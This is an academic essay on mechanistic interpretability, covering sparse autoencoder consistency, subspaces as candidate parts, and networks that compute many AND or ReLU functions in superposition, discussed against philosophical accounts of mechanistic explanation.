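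### When the best dictionary describes the wrong thing

Makelov and colleagues reproduced the excessive splitting in a case where they knew the right answer. They generated activations from two equally likely, round clouds of points with the same spread. The obvious description has two features, one for each cloud. But a large enough SAE with suitably random weights achieves a lower training loss than an ideal SAE with two latents. This holds for every strength of the sparsity penalty, even with unlimited data.

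Two latents can encode which cloud a point belongs to but not where in the cloud it lies. With many latents, some will happen to align with each point's position, which probably explains the improvement. More data won't fix this, because the larger dictionary really does better on the training objective.

A good score can also reflect chance directions, as Korznikov and others found with SAEs whose directions were barely trained. Makelov and colleagues ran a similar control on the task with the two names, but when they froze the decoder at its random starting point, the dictionary became much worse at editing the model. The two results are compatible because a test that requires the right change in a particular attribute is more demanding than a general score. Researchers should therefore run the frozen control on the same evaluation they use to argue that a latent is a part.

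A more fundamental worry applies even to a well-trained dictionary. Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its early layers turn each request into fifty numbers, such as height, neck length and thickness of fur. Its later layers produce the drawing from these numbers alone, and no part of those layers is specific to any species.

An SAE trained on the fifty numbers could easily have a latent for each species, such as giraffes or elephants. People ask for particular species, so the activations form clusters, and one latent per cluster is a very sparse description. With more latents, the dictionary might separate fat giraffes from thin ones. The later layers contain a general procedure that can also draw animals nobody has asked for, but a reader of the dictionary's labels would conclude that they store a catalogue of animals.

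The giraffe latent would probably pass the easier tests. It would recur across seeds because the clusters are in the data. It would respond to requests for giraffes, and ablating it would change the drawing by changing the fifty numbers. Mutual manipulability and agreement between seeds would therefore both support the wrong choice of parts.

An experimenter could run a better test by raising neck length by the same amount for a giraffe and a horse. If both drawings get longer necks and nothing else changes, the later layers use neck length as a separate variable. The prediction also applies to combinations of numbers that never occurred in training, which a catalogue of species does not cover.

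How far this applies to language models is unclear. The imaginary network does one thing all the time, so a large dictionary has plenty of latents available for species. A language model handles Latin grammar, computer code, chess and many other subjects, usually one or two at a time. Most of its variables are irrelevant to most texts, which makes them sparse even if the model combines them freely within each subject. A dictionary with limited room may also represent fifty attributes instead of thousands of animals, because this takes fewer latents. The blue square example shows what can happen when a dictionary has more room, and is a reason to expect the problem to grow with dictionary size.

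### Is consistency a good goal?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat agreement between training runs as a standard requirement. Without it, nobody can replicate a finding about a latent by training another dictionary, and researchers have to label the latents again after every run. Agreement would also help outsiders judge the labels for dictionaries trained on private data.

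They measure agreement by pairing latents one to one and averaging the absolute values of the cosines. Their best dictionaries for a language model's activations scored about 0.80. This score is an average similarity, while the 30 per cent reported for Llama is the share of latents that were shared, so the two figures can't be compared directly. An average of 0.80 would result if 70 per cent of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.45.

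They also adapt a theorem about when a sparse dictionary is unique. Suppose every input uses at most k features, the dictionary rebuilds the data exactly, and no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same activations. Then, given sufficiently varied data, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions are the same apart from the order and scale of their latents. In a synthetic test with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time, TopK dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for dictionaries with an ordinary sparsity penalty.

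On real models, Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues: TopK was the less stable type. This is probably because the synthetic test gave the TopK dictionaries the right number of latents and the right k, which nobody knows for a language model. The theorem also guarantees uniqueness only for a specially constructed set of k × C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The formula gives about 940,000 examples for the synthetic test, which succeeded with 50,000. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the number has more than 350 digits. Dictionaries may well agree with far less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

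Consistency is a sensible requirement for anyone who wants to build on another person's labels. But it becomes weaker evidence about parts as researchers pursue it. If they choose training methods because the resulting dictionaries agree, the agreement partly reflects that choice. Starting every dictionary from the same weights would be the extreme case. The arbitrary pieces of the name-order attribute and the imaginary giraffe latent are also consistent, so the comparison with other methods is still necessary.

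### Subspaces and curved surfaces as parts

Wimsatt's procedure includes explaining why agreement fails. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that some latents are unstable because two dictionaries may find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. The stable unit would then be a subspace, such as a plane, made up of all the combinations of a few directions.

They show that this can happen with an artificial dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features have their own unrelated directions, and the other twenty all lie in one plane. Eight features are active at a time. SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but latents for the other twenty reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. The twenty don't meet the condition in Song and colleagues' theorem, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so different pairs can sum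 to the same point.

An even simpler case appears in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which considers an autoencoder without a ReLU or a sparsity penalty. It rebuilds activations as ĥ = DEh, where E is the encoder and D the decoder. For any invertible matrix M,

(DM)(M⁻¹E) = DE,

so someone can change every direction in the dictionary without changing a single reconstruction. All the best solutions for a given sample keep the same subspace and discard the rest, but the training procedure determines which directions describe it. The sparsity penalty removes most of this freedom. Some of it can survive approximately among latents that tend to be active together, and the paper accordingly expects seeds to agree more reliably on the subspace than on the directions.

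Curved surfaces lead to the same ambiguity. GPT-2's activations for the days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle. A dictionary could cover a property that varies continuously around a circle, such as the time of day, with three latents 120 degrees apart. If all times are equally common, rotating the latents by 60 degrees gives an equally good dictionary. Each latent in one dictionary then has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest latent in the other, so by the usual rule none of them match, although both dictionaries describe the same circle. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Bhalla and others (2026) argue more generally that concepts with several dimensions allow many valid dictionaries, so disagreement between seeds is to be expected.

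On this view, the circle or its plane is a better candidate for a part than any latent. If the network adds six hours by rotating the point a quarter of the way around the circle, the operation acts on both dimensions together, not on any single direction separately. The part would then be two-dimensional, which the mechanists' account allows.

The evidence for such subspaces in real models is weaker than the examples suggest. In the main GPT-2 experiment, the unstable latents of each dictionary spanned the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions (59 to 65 per cent), while stable latents spanned about 80 per cent. A subspace found with one seed described the unstable latents of other seeds well, but even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture nearly 60 per cent of a typical direction. A classifier that predicted from a latent's direction whether it was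 unstable provides better evidence that the region is distinctive, because it worked about as well on dictionaries from other seeds as on the one it was trained on. But a region of several hundred dimensions is too large to be a useful part. It may contain many planes and circles, and Gerasimov and colleagues leave finding identifiable features within it to future work. They also say that their mechanism may not account for every unstable latent.

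Small subspaces can be ambiguous too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. To test whether a group of neurons carried a given variable, the researchers replaced its activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the proposed algorithm predicted. Several groups passed perfectly for the same algorithm, and more than one algorithm passed for the same network.

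Some of this multiplicity may be harmless. A network can carry the same value in two places, just as an organism can have two copies of a gene, and both copies can be real parts. Two incompatible algorithms are harder to accept, since they assign different operations to the same neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who want only prediction and control might not need a unique explanation. For researchers who want to identify the network's parts, the results mean that an intervention on a subspace can succeed completely without establishing which operation the network performs there.

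## Networks built to compute every pairwise AND on shared neurons

Even in a network small enough to compute only XOR, researchers could not settle which operation the neurons performed. Choosing the weights by hand removes that problem. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents networks designed to compute many more functions than they have neurons. We know what these networks were built to compute, so the remaining dispute is whether their operations are separate.

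The simplest task they study is called universal AND. The input is a list of features that are either on (1) or off (0), and only a few are on at once. For every pair of features, the network must compute whether both are on, and each of these computations is called a gate. One neuron can compute one gate, because ReLU(A + B − 1) is 1 when features A and B are both on and 0 otherwise. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so this approach would take that many neurons.

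### Half a million gates on 10,000 neurons

Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with each weight set to 1, and give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron's output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none is active. They read A AND B by averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both A and B.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each possible connection exists with probability 0.1. A typical neuron is connected to 100 features. It therefore contributes to about 4,950 gates, the number of pairs among 100 features. A typical gate uses about 100 neurons (10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1). The reading for A AND B then depends on the input as follows:

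- If only A and B are on, each of the 100 neurons outputs 2 − 1 = 1, so the reading is exactly 1.
- If only A is on, they all output 0.
- If A and C are on, about 10 of the 100 neurons are also connected to C. Those 10 output 1 and the others 0, so the reading is about 0.1 when it should be 0.
- If A, B and C are all on, the same 10 neurons output 2 and the others 1, so the reading is about 1.1.

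The interference varies from gate to gate because the connections are random. When two features are on, the highest reading from any gate whose AND is false is about a third, by a rough calculation. A cut-off at one half would therefore almost certainly give the right answer for all 499,500 gates on such inputs.

Removing a single neuron lowers the output of thousands of gates by about 1 per cent each, so someone who studied this layer by removing one neuron at a time would learn very little. Bechtel and Richardson, in the chapter "Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery" and the one after it, call this the analytic strategy, in which researchers isolate a component and then find out what it does. They contrast it with a synthetic strategy, in which researchers first guess the operations and then look for the components that perform them. The synthetic strategy would work much better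 here, because anyone who suspected that the layer computes ANDs would know which neurons to average.

The theorem behind the example is about much larger networks. If the number of active features and the permitted error are fixed, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features, and that power is eight in the proof. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features this factor alone is about 25 billion, so the theorem doesn't indicate how many neurons a practical network would need.

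### Features without neurons of their own

In the example, every feature arrives on its own input line. Hänni and colleagues also cover the case in which the inputs are already in superposition. As before, let the columns of W be the feature directions, so that the layer receives h = Wf. Let C be the table of random connections, with a 1 wherever a neuron is connected to a feature. The layer computes

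ReLU(CWᵀh − 1).

Multiplying h by Wᵀ would give an approximate value for each feature, and multiplying the result by C would add up those values over each neuron's subset. But the network contains only the single weight matrix CWᵀ, so it never computes the 1,000 feature values separately.

Overlaps between the input features cause errors. Suppose the features arrive along random directions in 500 dimensions and only A is on. Each neuron connected to A also picks up A's overlaps with the roughly 99 other features in its subset, and these add up to a typical error of 0.45. The errors are negative about as often as positive, but the ReLU removes the negative ones, so the reading for A AND B averages about 0.2 when it should be 0. To keep such errors small, Hänni and colleagues need the number of neurons to grow roughly as the square root of the number of features, much faster than a power of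 the logarithm.

### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

A network can store d′ features in on the order of log d′ dimensions if at most a fixed number of features are on at once and a separate linear readout must recover each one to within a fixed tolerance. Doubling the number of features then adds only a fixed number of dimensions. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that, for certain families of tasks, computing features takes many more neurons than storing them.

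In one of these families, each task is an ordered list of d′ pairs of features, and the network must output their ANDs in that order. The same architecture must handle every task in the family, and only the weights change, so the weights must contain enough information to identify the task. There are d′! ways to order d′ gates, so a network that never makes mistakes needs at least log₂(d′!) bits of weights, which is on the order of d′ log d′. For 499,500 gates, this is about 8.7 million bits. At eight bits per weight, a single square layer would have to be at least about 1,050 neurons wide. More generally, if the number of layers and bits per weight are fixed and each layer's weights form a square matrix, the width must be at least on the order of √(d′ log d′).

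The harder part of the proof shows that the bound still holds, up to a constant factor, if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction, less than one half, of the inputs. This fraction is measured only over inputs that turn on exactly the two features of a listed pair. Otherwise, a network that always outputs "no" could pass when the list is short, because it would be right on most pairs.

The bound applies to the whole family of tasks, and a network for one particular task can be much smaller. Universal AND is a single task, so the weights don't have to specify which gates to compute, and random connections are good enough. The layer of Hänni and colleagues can therefore have fewer neurons than the bound without contradicting it. Computing particular gates in a particular order would require putting that information into the readouts, and a fair comparison would count those as weights too.

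Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to the bound, using on the order of √d′ log d′ neurons. If at most two features are on, these networks give exact answers once each output is set to 0 or 1 with a cut-off at one half. If up to v features can be on, the network size grows by a factor on the order of v2ᵛ log d, where d is the number of input features. Going from two active features to ten raises v2ᵛ from 8 to 10,240. A better design might avoid some of this growth.

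The arrangement of the gates depends on how many outputs each feature affects. When every feature affects only a few, each output has its own channel, a group of neurons that receives both of its inputs. The channels overlap, but each is designed for a specific gate. Features that affect many outputs need other methods, because their channels would overlap too often. Universal AND is an extreme case, since each of the 1,000 features affects 999 outputs.

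### Keeping errors small over many layers

One layer's errors become part of the next layer's input. If nothing removes them, they may grow exponentially with depth. For a single number, two ReLUs are enough to correct the error:

2 ReLU(x − ¼) − 2 ReLU(x − ¾)

is 0 for every x below ¼ and 1 for every x above ¾. It turns a reading of 0.1 into 0 and a reading of 1.1 into 1.

Giving every gate its own pair of ReLUs would use up the neurons that superposition was meant to save. Hänni and colleagues therefore round a code that all the features share. Each feature has a random pattern of −1s, 0s and 1s, and the code is the sum of the active features' patterns. If few features are active, most positions in the sum should be −1, 0 or 1, so the layer can remove small errors from the whole state by rounding each position, without separating the features.

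Their deep network alternates layers of gates with layers of error correction. It can imitate a circuit with n gates in each layer and at most k of them on at once. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs a width on the order of n^(2/3)k² and twice as many layers as the circuit. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep the circuit this sparse. The proof is less complete than the one for a single layer, and Shi and colleagues describe it as a sketch with draft supporting material.

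A large network can also run many small networks in superposition, each with its own task, even if it has fewer neurons per layer than the small networks have in total. The large network holds copies of each small-network neuron on several of its own neurons, arranged so that any two neurons from different small networks share at most one large-network neuron. Averaging the copies gives the small-network neuron's value. This works if only a few of the small networks are active at once and small disturbances don't affect the inactive ones.

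Here it is easy to underestimate the errors by checking only one layer. In the first layer, the active networks leak into the inactive ones, with a typical error of about √(zd/D). In the second layer, leaks from a great many inactive networks flow back into the active ones. From then on, the error in an active network at layer l is about

√((l − 1)zTd²/D²).

If a large network of width D = 10,000 contains T = 10,000 small networks of width d = 10, with z = 5 active at once, the error relative to a signal of size 1 is 0.07 in the first layer, 0.22 in the second and 0.67 in the tenth, ignoring constant factors. The error stays small only if Td² is well below D²/z. The small networks together therefore can't have more weights than the large one, although a layer of the same width could *store* exponentially many features.

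The error would be even larger if each small network used more of the large network's neurons, because a neuron that passes on an active network's signal also passes on any noise that reaches it. This design therefore depends on each small network using only a small fraction of the neurons.

### The argument that the operations are integrated

These designs are the best support for the view that a network can have readable features without separable operations. In universal AND with superposed inputs, the features arrive on overlapping directions and go straight into sums over random subsets, so they are never unpacked onto neurons of their own. A AND B exists only as an average over 100 neurons, each of which is also used for thousands of other gates, and no neuron computes any gate by itself. If the next layer also computes in superposition, its weights combine that average with many others,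 and the value of A AND B never appears as a separate number.

An observer could therefore read all of the layer's input features and output gates, yet be unable to find a neuron that computes any single AND by itself. Changing a neuron to alter one gate would also alter thousands of others. Even a sparse autoencoder that recovered all the inputs and outputs perfectly would not show how the computation is distributed across the neurons, because it would describe only what the layer receives and produces.

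If this is right, Silberstein and Chemero would say that the layer has no mechanistic explanation, because they define mechanistic explanation by localization and decomposition. They say in an earlier version of their paper that both can fail "on any non-trivial construal of these concepts". In such cases, they think the explanation lies in the overall pattern of connections and its dynamics. In a later chapter, they argue that mechanists can't avoid the problem by dropping the requirement of localization and decomposition, because little would then distinguish a mechanistic explanation from any other causal explanation.

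Universal AND fits part of this description. The proof that it works depends on the number of neurons, the probability of a connection and the number of active features. These are all properties of the network or its inputs as a whole, and the proof doesn't involve tracing the connections of any particular neuron.

### How separate the gates are

However, the layer has more division of labour than the integration argument suggests. The 100 neurons connected to both A and B form a definite group. If someone removes all of them, the damage is very uneven:

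| Gates | Number of gates | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 100% |
| Other gates that involve A or B | 1,996 | about 10% |
| All remaining gates | 497,503 | about 1% |

Removing 100 neurons at random would weaken every gate by about 1 per cent. So the group has a special relation to A AND B, even though no single neuron in it does. The new mechanists allow a component to be spread out and to serve several processes, as this group is and does. Calling the group a component is also a substantive claim, because it predicts a pattern of damage that might not have occurred.

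An engineer could also switch off A AND B without changing these neurons, by removing its average from the next layer's sums. This would leave the other gates as they were, but it would only disconnect A AND B from the rest of the network, because the 100 neurons would still compute it.

In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston replies more generally to Silberstein and Chemero, arguing that complexity refutes only *atomism*, the view that one can specify what each part does with little reference to the rest of the system. Contextualism, a weaker view, allows a part's function to change with context, as long as the parts have distinct functions within each context.

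Universal AND suits contextualism well. When only A and B are on, the neurons with a nonzero output are exactly those connected to both, and together they compute A AND B. On another input, some of the same neurons help compute a different AND. The gate a neuron helps compute therefore depends on the context, although the neuron always follows the same rule of outputting the amount by which the number of active features in its subset exceeds one.

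### Why the gates are separate only on sparse inputs

Simon's idea of near-decomposability explains how operations that share neurons can still be almost independent. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperature differences within a room nearly disappear after a few hours, but differences between rooms take several days to even out. Over those days, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperature changes.

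The gates also affect one another in aggregate. When A is on and B is off, each additional active feature adds about 0.1 to the reading for A AND B, so one can estimate the disturbance from the number of other active features without knowing which ones they are.

But each gate shares some of its neurons with almost all the others, so the wiring alone doesn't make this layer nearly decomposable. The shares in the table add up to about 5,200 for the other gates, compared with 1 for A AND B itself. These overlaps do little harm only because almost all the gates are off at any time.

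Simon's other example, a gas, is closer to this case. At low density, one can treat each molecule as independent because the forces between molecules are negligible, but one can't do this for the same gas at high density. In universal AND, the number of features that are on corresponds to density.

The average readings for A AND B show what happens as the input becomes more crowded:

| Other features on | Neither A nor B on | Only A on | Both A and B on |
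|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 98 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 10.8 |

With eight other features on, a false gate can have a reading of 0.8, so a cut-off at one half no longer works. Raising the cut-off according to how many features are on could still correct for this. But with 98 others on, A and B each add 1 to the reading when turned on, whether or not the other is on. The neurons are then only adding, so they compute no AND that could be assigned to any component.

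A neuron helps to compute A AND B only if none of the other active features is in its subset. Otherwise its input is already at or above the ReLU's threshold before A or B comes on, and it simply adds A and B. With k other features on, the proportion of neurons that still help is 0.9ᵏ, which is 43 per cent for eight other features and practically zero for 98. *Decomposing complexity* recommended asking how far a system's local causal laws depend on context, and for this layer 0.9ᵏ is a precise answer.

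A designer could make the layer tolerate more active features at once by using fewer connections. If each neuron were connected to one feature in 100, about 37 per cent of the neurons relevant to a gate would still help when 98 other features were on. But to keep 100 neurons per gate, the layer would need a million neurons, about twice as many as if every gate had its own neuron.

Other designs may better handle inputs with many active features, but there is reason to doubt that any could work without sparsity. Adler and Shavit report that the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false if a single layer with even modest superposition could compute arbitrary lists of ANDs correctly for every possible input. The conjecture, a standard one in complexity theory, is roughly that no algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection of 0–1 vectors much faster than by comparing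 every pair.

The reply to the integration argument therefore depends on the inputs as well as on the network. The same weights perform nearly separate operations when few features are on at once, but stop performing them when many are. Anyone who claims that a layer's operations are separable should therefore state how many features are on at once. An experiment that tests features in isolation could make the operations look more separate than they are in normal use.

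### Readable ANDs in a random layer

Hänni and colleagues proved that pairwise ANDs can be read from a layer with random weights if the layer is wide enough. In one such layer, each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and there are no biases. To read A AND B, one adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the rest, and rescales the result.

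If only A and B are on, the average output is about 0.80 for the neurons with matching signs and 0.33 for the others, a difference of about 0.47. If only A is on, the average is about 0.40 for both groups, so the difference is about zero. The error shrinks as the layer gets wider.

A probe trained to detect A AND B on such a layer could succeed even though the layer had never learned anything. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that a successful probe, or a direction that explains much of the variance, may not be strong evidence that a model uses a concept. They apply the same caution to the features that sparse autoencoders find.

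The same caution applies to counting the gates in universal AND. If the next layer uses only 1,000 of the 499,500 gates, the other readable ANDs are by-products, not operations in the network's mechanism. A typical neuron then contributes to about 10 of the gates the next layer uses, compared with 4,950 of all the readable gates. Counting every readable gate would exaggerate both how much the layer computes and how integrated its operations are.

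The random layer also differs from the designed one in that every one of its neurons contributes to the readout of every gate. In a random layer of 10,000 neurons, there is no group of 100 whose removal would destroy A AND B and leave most other gates nearly intact. The designed layer has such groups because each neuron connects to only a tenth of the features.

Probing can't distinguish these two kinds of layer, because the ANDs are readable in both. The theorems also don't show which kind, if either, training tends to produce. To find out, researchers would have to remove groups of neurons from a trained network and measure how the damage is spread across the functions its later layers use.

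## A trained network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons

Training can produce a layer that computes more functions than it has neurons, but one small network that seemed to do so got its good results in another way. Three papers resolved this between January 2025 and July 2026. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote all three, so the dispute is partly researchers correcting their own work.

### The apparent saving

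In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tested a method for decomposing weights on a small network with shared neurons. The network receives 100 features, most of them zero on any one input and the rest between −1 and 1. For each feature x, it has to output x + ReLU(x), but it has only 50 neurons, each with a ReLU.

A residual connection adds the input to the neurons' output. This supplies the x term, so the neurons only need to compute ReLU(x) for each feature. The trained network's average squared error was only about 0.06 per active feature. The obvious approach, giving one neuron to each of 50 features and ignoring the rest, would give about 0.083, because half the features are ignored and each of those adds an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active.

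The network's weights also suggested that the same neurons contribute to several features. Braun and colleagues measured each contribution by multiplying how strongly the neuron reads the feature by how strongly it affects that feature's output. But they weren't sure that this was computation in superposition, because they suspected that it depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation".

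### A second task hidden in the first

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The 100 features don't travel along separate lines. A fixed random matrix first turns them into directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and the same matrix reads them out at the end. Random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.03, so the readout for each feature picks up a little of all the others. Training rewards the neurons for cancelling this mixture as well. If x now stands for the whole list of features, the neurons' real target is

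ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a table of small numbers that says how much of each feature to add to the output for every other.

One would expect the extra job to make the task harder. An example with two features and a single neuron shows how it can do the opposite. Let the targets be ReLU(x₁) + mx₂ and ReLU(x₂) + mx₁, with m zero or positive, and suppose that only one feature is active at a time. If the neuron serves feature 1 and ignores feature 2, the average squared error is proportional to

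½ + (3/2)m².

If the neuron instead reads x₁ + x₂ and sends the same output to both features, the best it can do is

½ − m + (3/2)m².

Sharing the neuron gains nothing when m = 0. As m grows from zero, the error falls almost in proportion to m, then rises again beyond m = ⅓. The shared neuron does well because the mixing makes the two targets more alike, not because it gets better at computing two ReLUs.

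Bhagat and colleagues found the same pattern at full size. They trained networks directly on the target ReLU(x) + Mx and varied the size of the random numbers in M. As these numbers grew, the loss first fell almost in proportion to their size, then rose again. Shi and colleagues put the best size near 0.03. Without M, the networks did no better than one that ignores half the features.

Braun and colleagues had suggested that the residual connection merely helped training find a good solution. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with M and then continued training it without M. If the network had learned to compute 100 ReLUs, it should have kept most of its advantage over the obvious solution. Instead, its loss immediately rose to the level of the obvious solution or above. They also found that the neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions in which M has positive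 eigenvalues. In the two-feature example, the only such direction is the one the shared neuron reads, x₁ + x₂.

Shi and colleagues note that these results come from single training runs without error bars, and Bhagat and colleagues didn't work out everything the network does. But if the network was computing the ReLUs in superposition, it's hard to explain both the failure without M and the sudden loss of the advantage.

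Braun and colleagues were right that the features shared neurons, but they misdescribed what the network was doing. It outperformed the obvious solution at something other than the task they had set it. This mistake matters to anyone looking for parts, because an explanation of how those neurons compute 100 ReLUs would have explained something that wasn't happening.

### Changing how training counts errors

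Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of the first paper, suggested in a comment that penalizing large errors more heavily in training might produce real sharing. The online post for the third paper credits his comment for the idea. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square.

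The example with one neuron also shows why the power matters. Set m to 0 and let one feature be active at 1. A neuron that serves only feature 1 makes no error when feature 1 is active and an error of 1 when feature 2 is. A shared neuron that sends ½ to both outputs always makes two errors of ½, because one output should be 1 and the other 0. If the loss is the q-th power of the error, the averages are

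½ for the neuron that serves one feature, and 2 × (½)^q for the shared neuron.

The two losses are equal when q = 2, and the shared neuron has the lower loss for every larger q. At q = 4 its loss is ⅛, compared with ½ for the alternative.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried raising the error in the training loss to the powers 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. Each power produced a network that handled all 100 features about equally well, with the error varying between features by only 3 to 5 per cent of its average. Under squared error, the same network learned half the features and ignored the rest. Under the fourth-power loss, a network that ignores half the features has about 28 times the loss of the trained one. Adding a constant to the outputs for the ignored features, which is the best correction possible without sharing neurons, lowers this only to 26 times.

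Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar effect in 400 small networks of up to 400 neurons. They measured how much the other features leak into the best linear readout of one feature, and compared this with the lowest leakage possible for that number of features and neurons. Networks trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum, while those trained on the fourth power of the error were within 0.02 per cent of it. The second result shows that training on the fourth power kept all the features readable, but it isn't evidence that training found an especially clever arrangement, because random directions also come within 0.05 per cent of the minimum.

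The same 50 neurons can therefore compute the functions jointly or divide them up, depending on how the training loss counts errors. Language models are trained with a different loss on a far more varied task, so neither result is much evidence of what to expect in them.

### Codewords

In the one-neuron example, sharing the neuron lowers the loss but leaves the two features indistinguishable, because their outputs are always equal. A network with 50 neurons can avoid this by using a different set of neurons for each feature, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the trained network does this.

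The weights from the features to the neurons fall into two well-separated groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to between five and seven neurons, which the researchers call its *codeword*. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. When only one feature is positive, the neurons in its codeword switch on and the small negative weights keep the others off.

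The weights from the neurons to the outputs, called the decoder, approximate a scaled pseudoinverse of the incoming weights. A pseudoinverse is the linear map that comes closest to undoing another when it can't be undone exactly. Because the codewords overlap so little, the decoder reads each feature mainly from the neurons in its own codeword. The outputs are all somewhat too small, with a feature at 1 producing about 0.81, because scaling them down reduces the leak from active features into the outputs of inactive ones that share their neurons.

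Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a *swap test* to check whether the decoder identifies the active feature by its codeword. They activated one feature, recorded the activations of the neurons in its codeword, and placed those values on the neurons of another feature's codeword of the same length. For every pair they could test, the second feature then had the largest output. So the feature the decoder identifies depends on which neurons are active, not on their exact values.

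They also tried to replace the network with a much simpler description. Given the list of codewords, it has only three adjustable numbers: one weight for every neuron inside a codeword, one for every neuron outside it, and a scale for the decoder. The table compares its fourth-power loss with that of other networks:

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Three numbers, with the trained network's codewords | 1.13 |
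| Three numbers, with designed codewords that overlap as little as possible | 1.12 |
| Three numbers, with designed codewords and no attempt to reduce overlap | 1.67 |
| One neuron for each of 50 features | about 28 |
| Random weights | about 56 |

The designed codewords in the table all have five neurons and use every neuron equally often. They do as well as the learned ones, so it hardly matters which neurons make up which codeword, as long as the overlaps are small. Retraining the network would presumably produce a different set of codewords. That would be a difference between two networks, whereas sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds produce different dictionaries for the same network.

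The remaining 13 per cent is only partly understood. The weights within codewords aren't all equal, and making them equal reduces accuracy. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But weights fitted for a designed code in which every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords varied almost as much, so something else must also affect them. The decoder also differs slightly from a pseudoinverse in ways nobody has explained. Letting either the incoming weights or the decoder vary freely reduces the loss to about 1.05 times that of the trained network.

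This explanation is good by the standards of the field, but the network is very simple, with one hidden layer. Its learned codewords resemble the random connections in networks designed to compute ANDs, but it lacks the layers that clean up errors in the deeper designs. In a network ten times as large, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim again found the error spread fairly evenly, but they didn't check whether the network used codewords. They report that Gibson (2026) independently found similar codes in networks that had to identify which inputs were active.

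### When two features meet in one neuron

The effect of overlapping codewords is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand. It has four neurons and six features, and each feature has a different pair of neurons as its codeword:

| Feature | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |

Each feature is −1, 0 or 1. A neuron adds up the values of its three features and applies a ReLU. The output for a feature is

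ReLU(2 × average − 1),

where the average is over the two neurons in its codeword. The right output is 1 for a feature at 1, and 0 for any other.

| Input | Neurons 1 to 4 | Outputs for A to F | Right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A = 1 and B = 1 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A = 1 and B = −1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
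| D = 1 and B = −1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |

When one feature is 1 and the rest are 0, the network always gives the right answer, because that feature's two neurons average 1 and no other feature's neurons average more than ½.

When A and B are both 1, the neurons' activations are 2, 1, 1, 0 and the outputs are wrong. A better readout could correct the outputs, because no other input with at most two active features produces those activations.

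When A is 1 and B is −1, the two features cancel in neuron 1, which leaves only neuron 2 active. The last row of the table, where D should be 1 instead of A, produces exactly the same activations, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. The features arrived on separate lines and didn't interfere before they reached the neurons. The information was lost in the operation they share, when the neurons applied their ReLUs.

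This happens because ReLU(x + y) equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) when x and y have the same sign, so a neuron's output for two such features is the sum of its outputs for each alone. If x and y have opposite signs, the two expressions differ. For example, when x = 1 and y = −1, ReLU(x + y) is 0 and ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) is 1.

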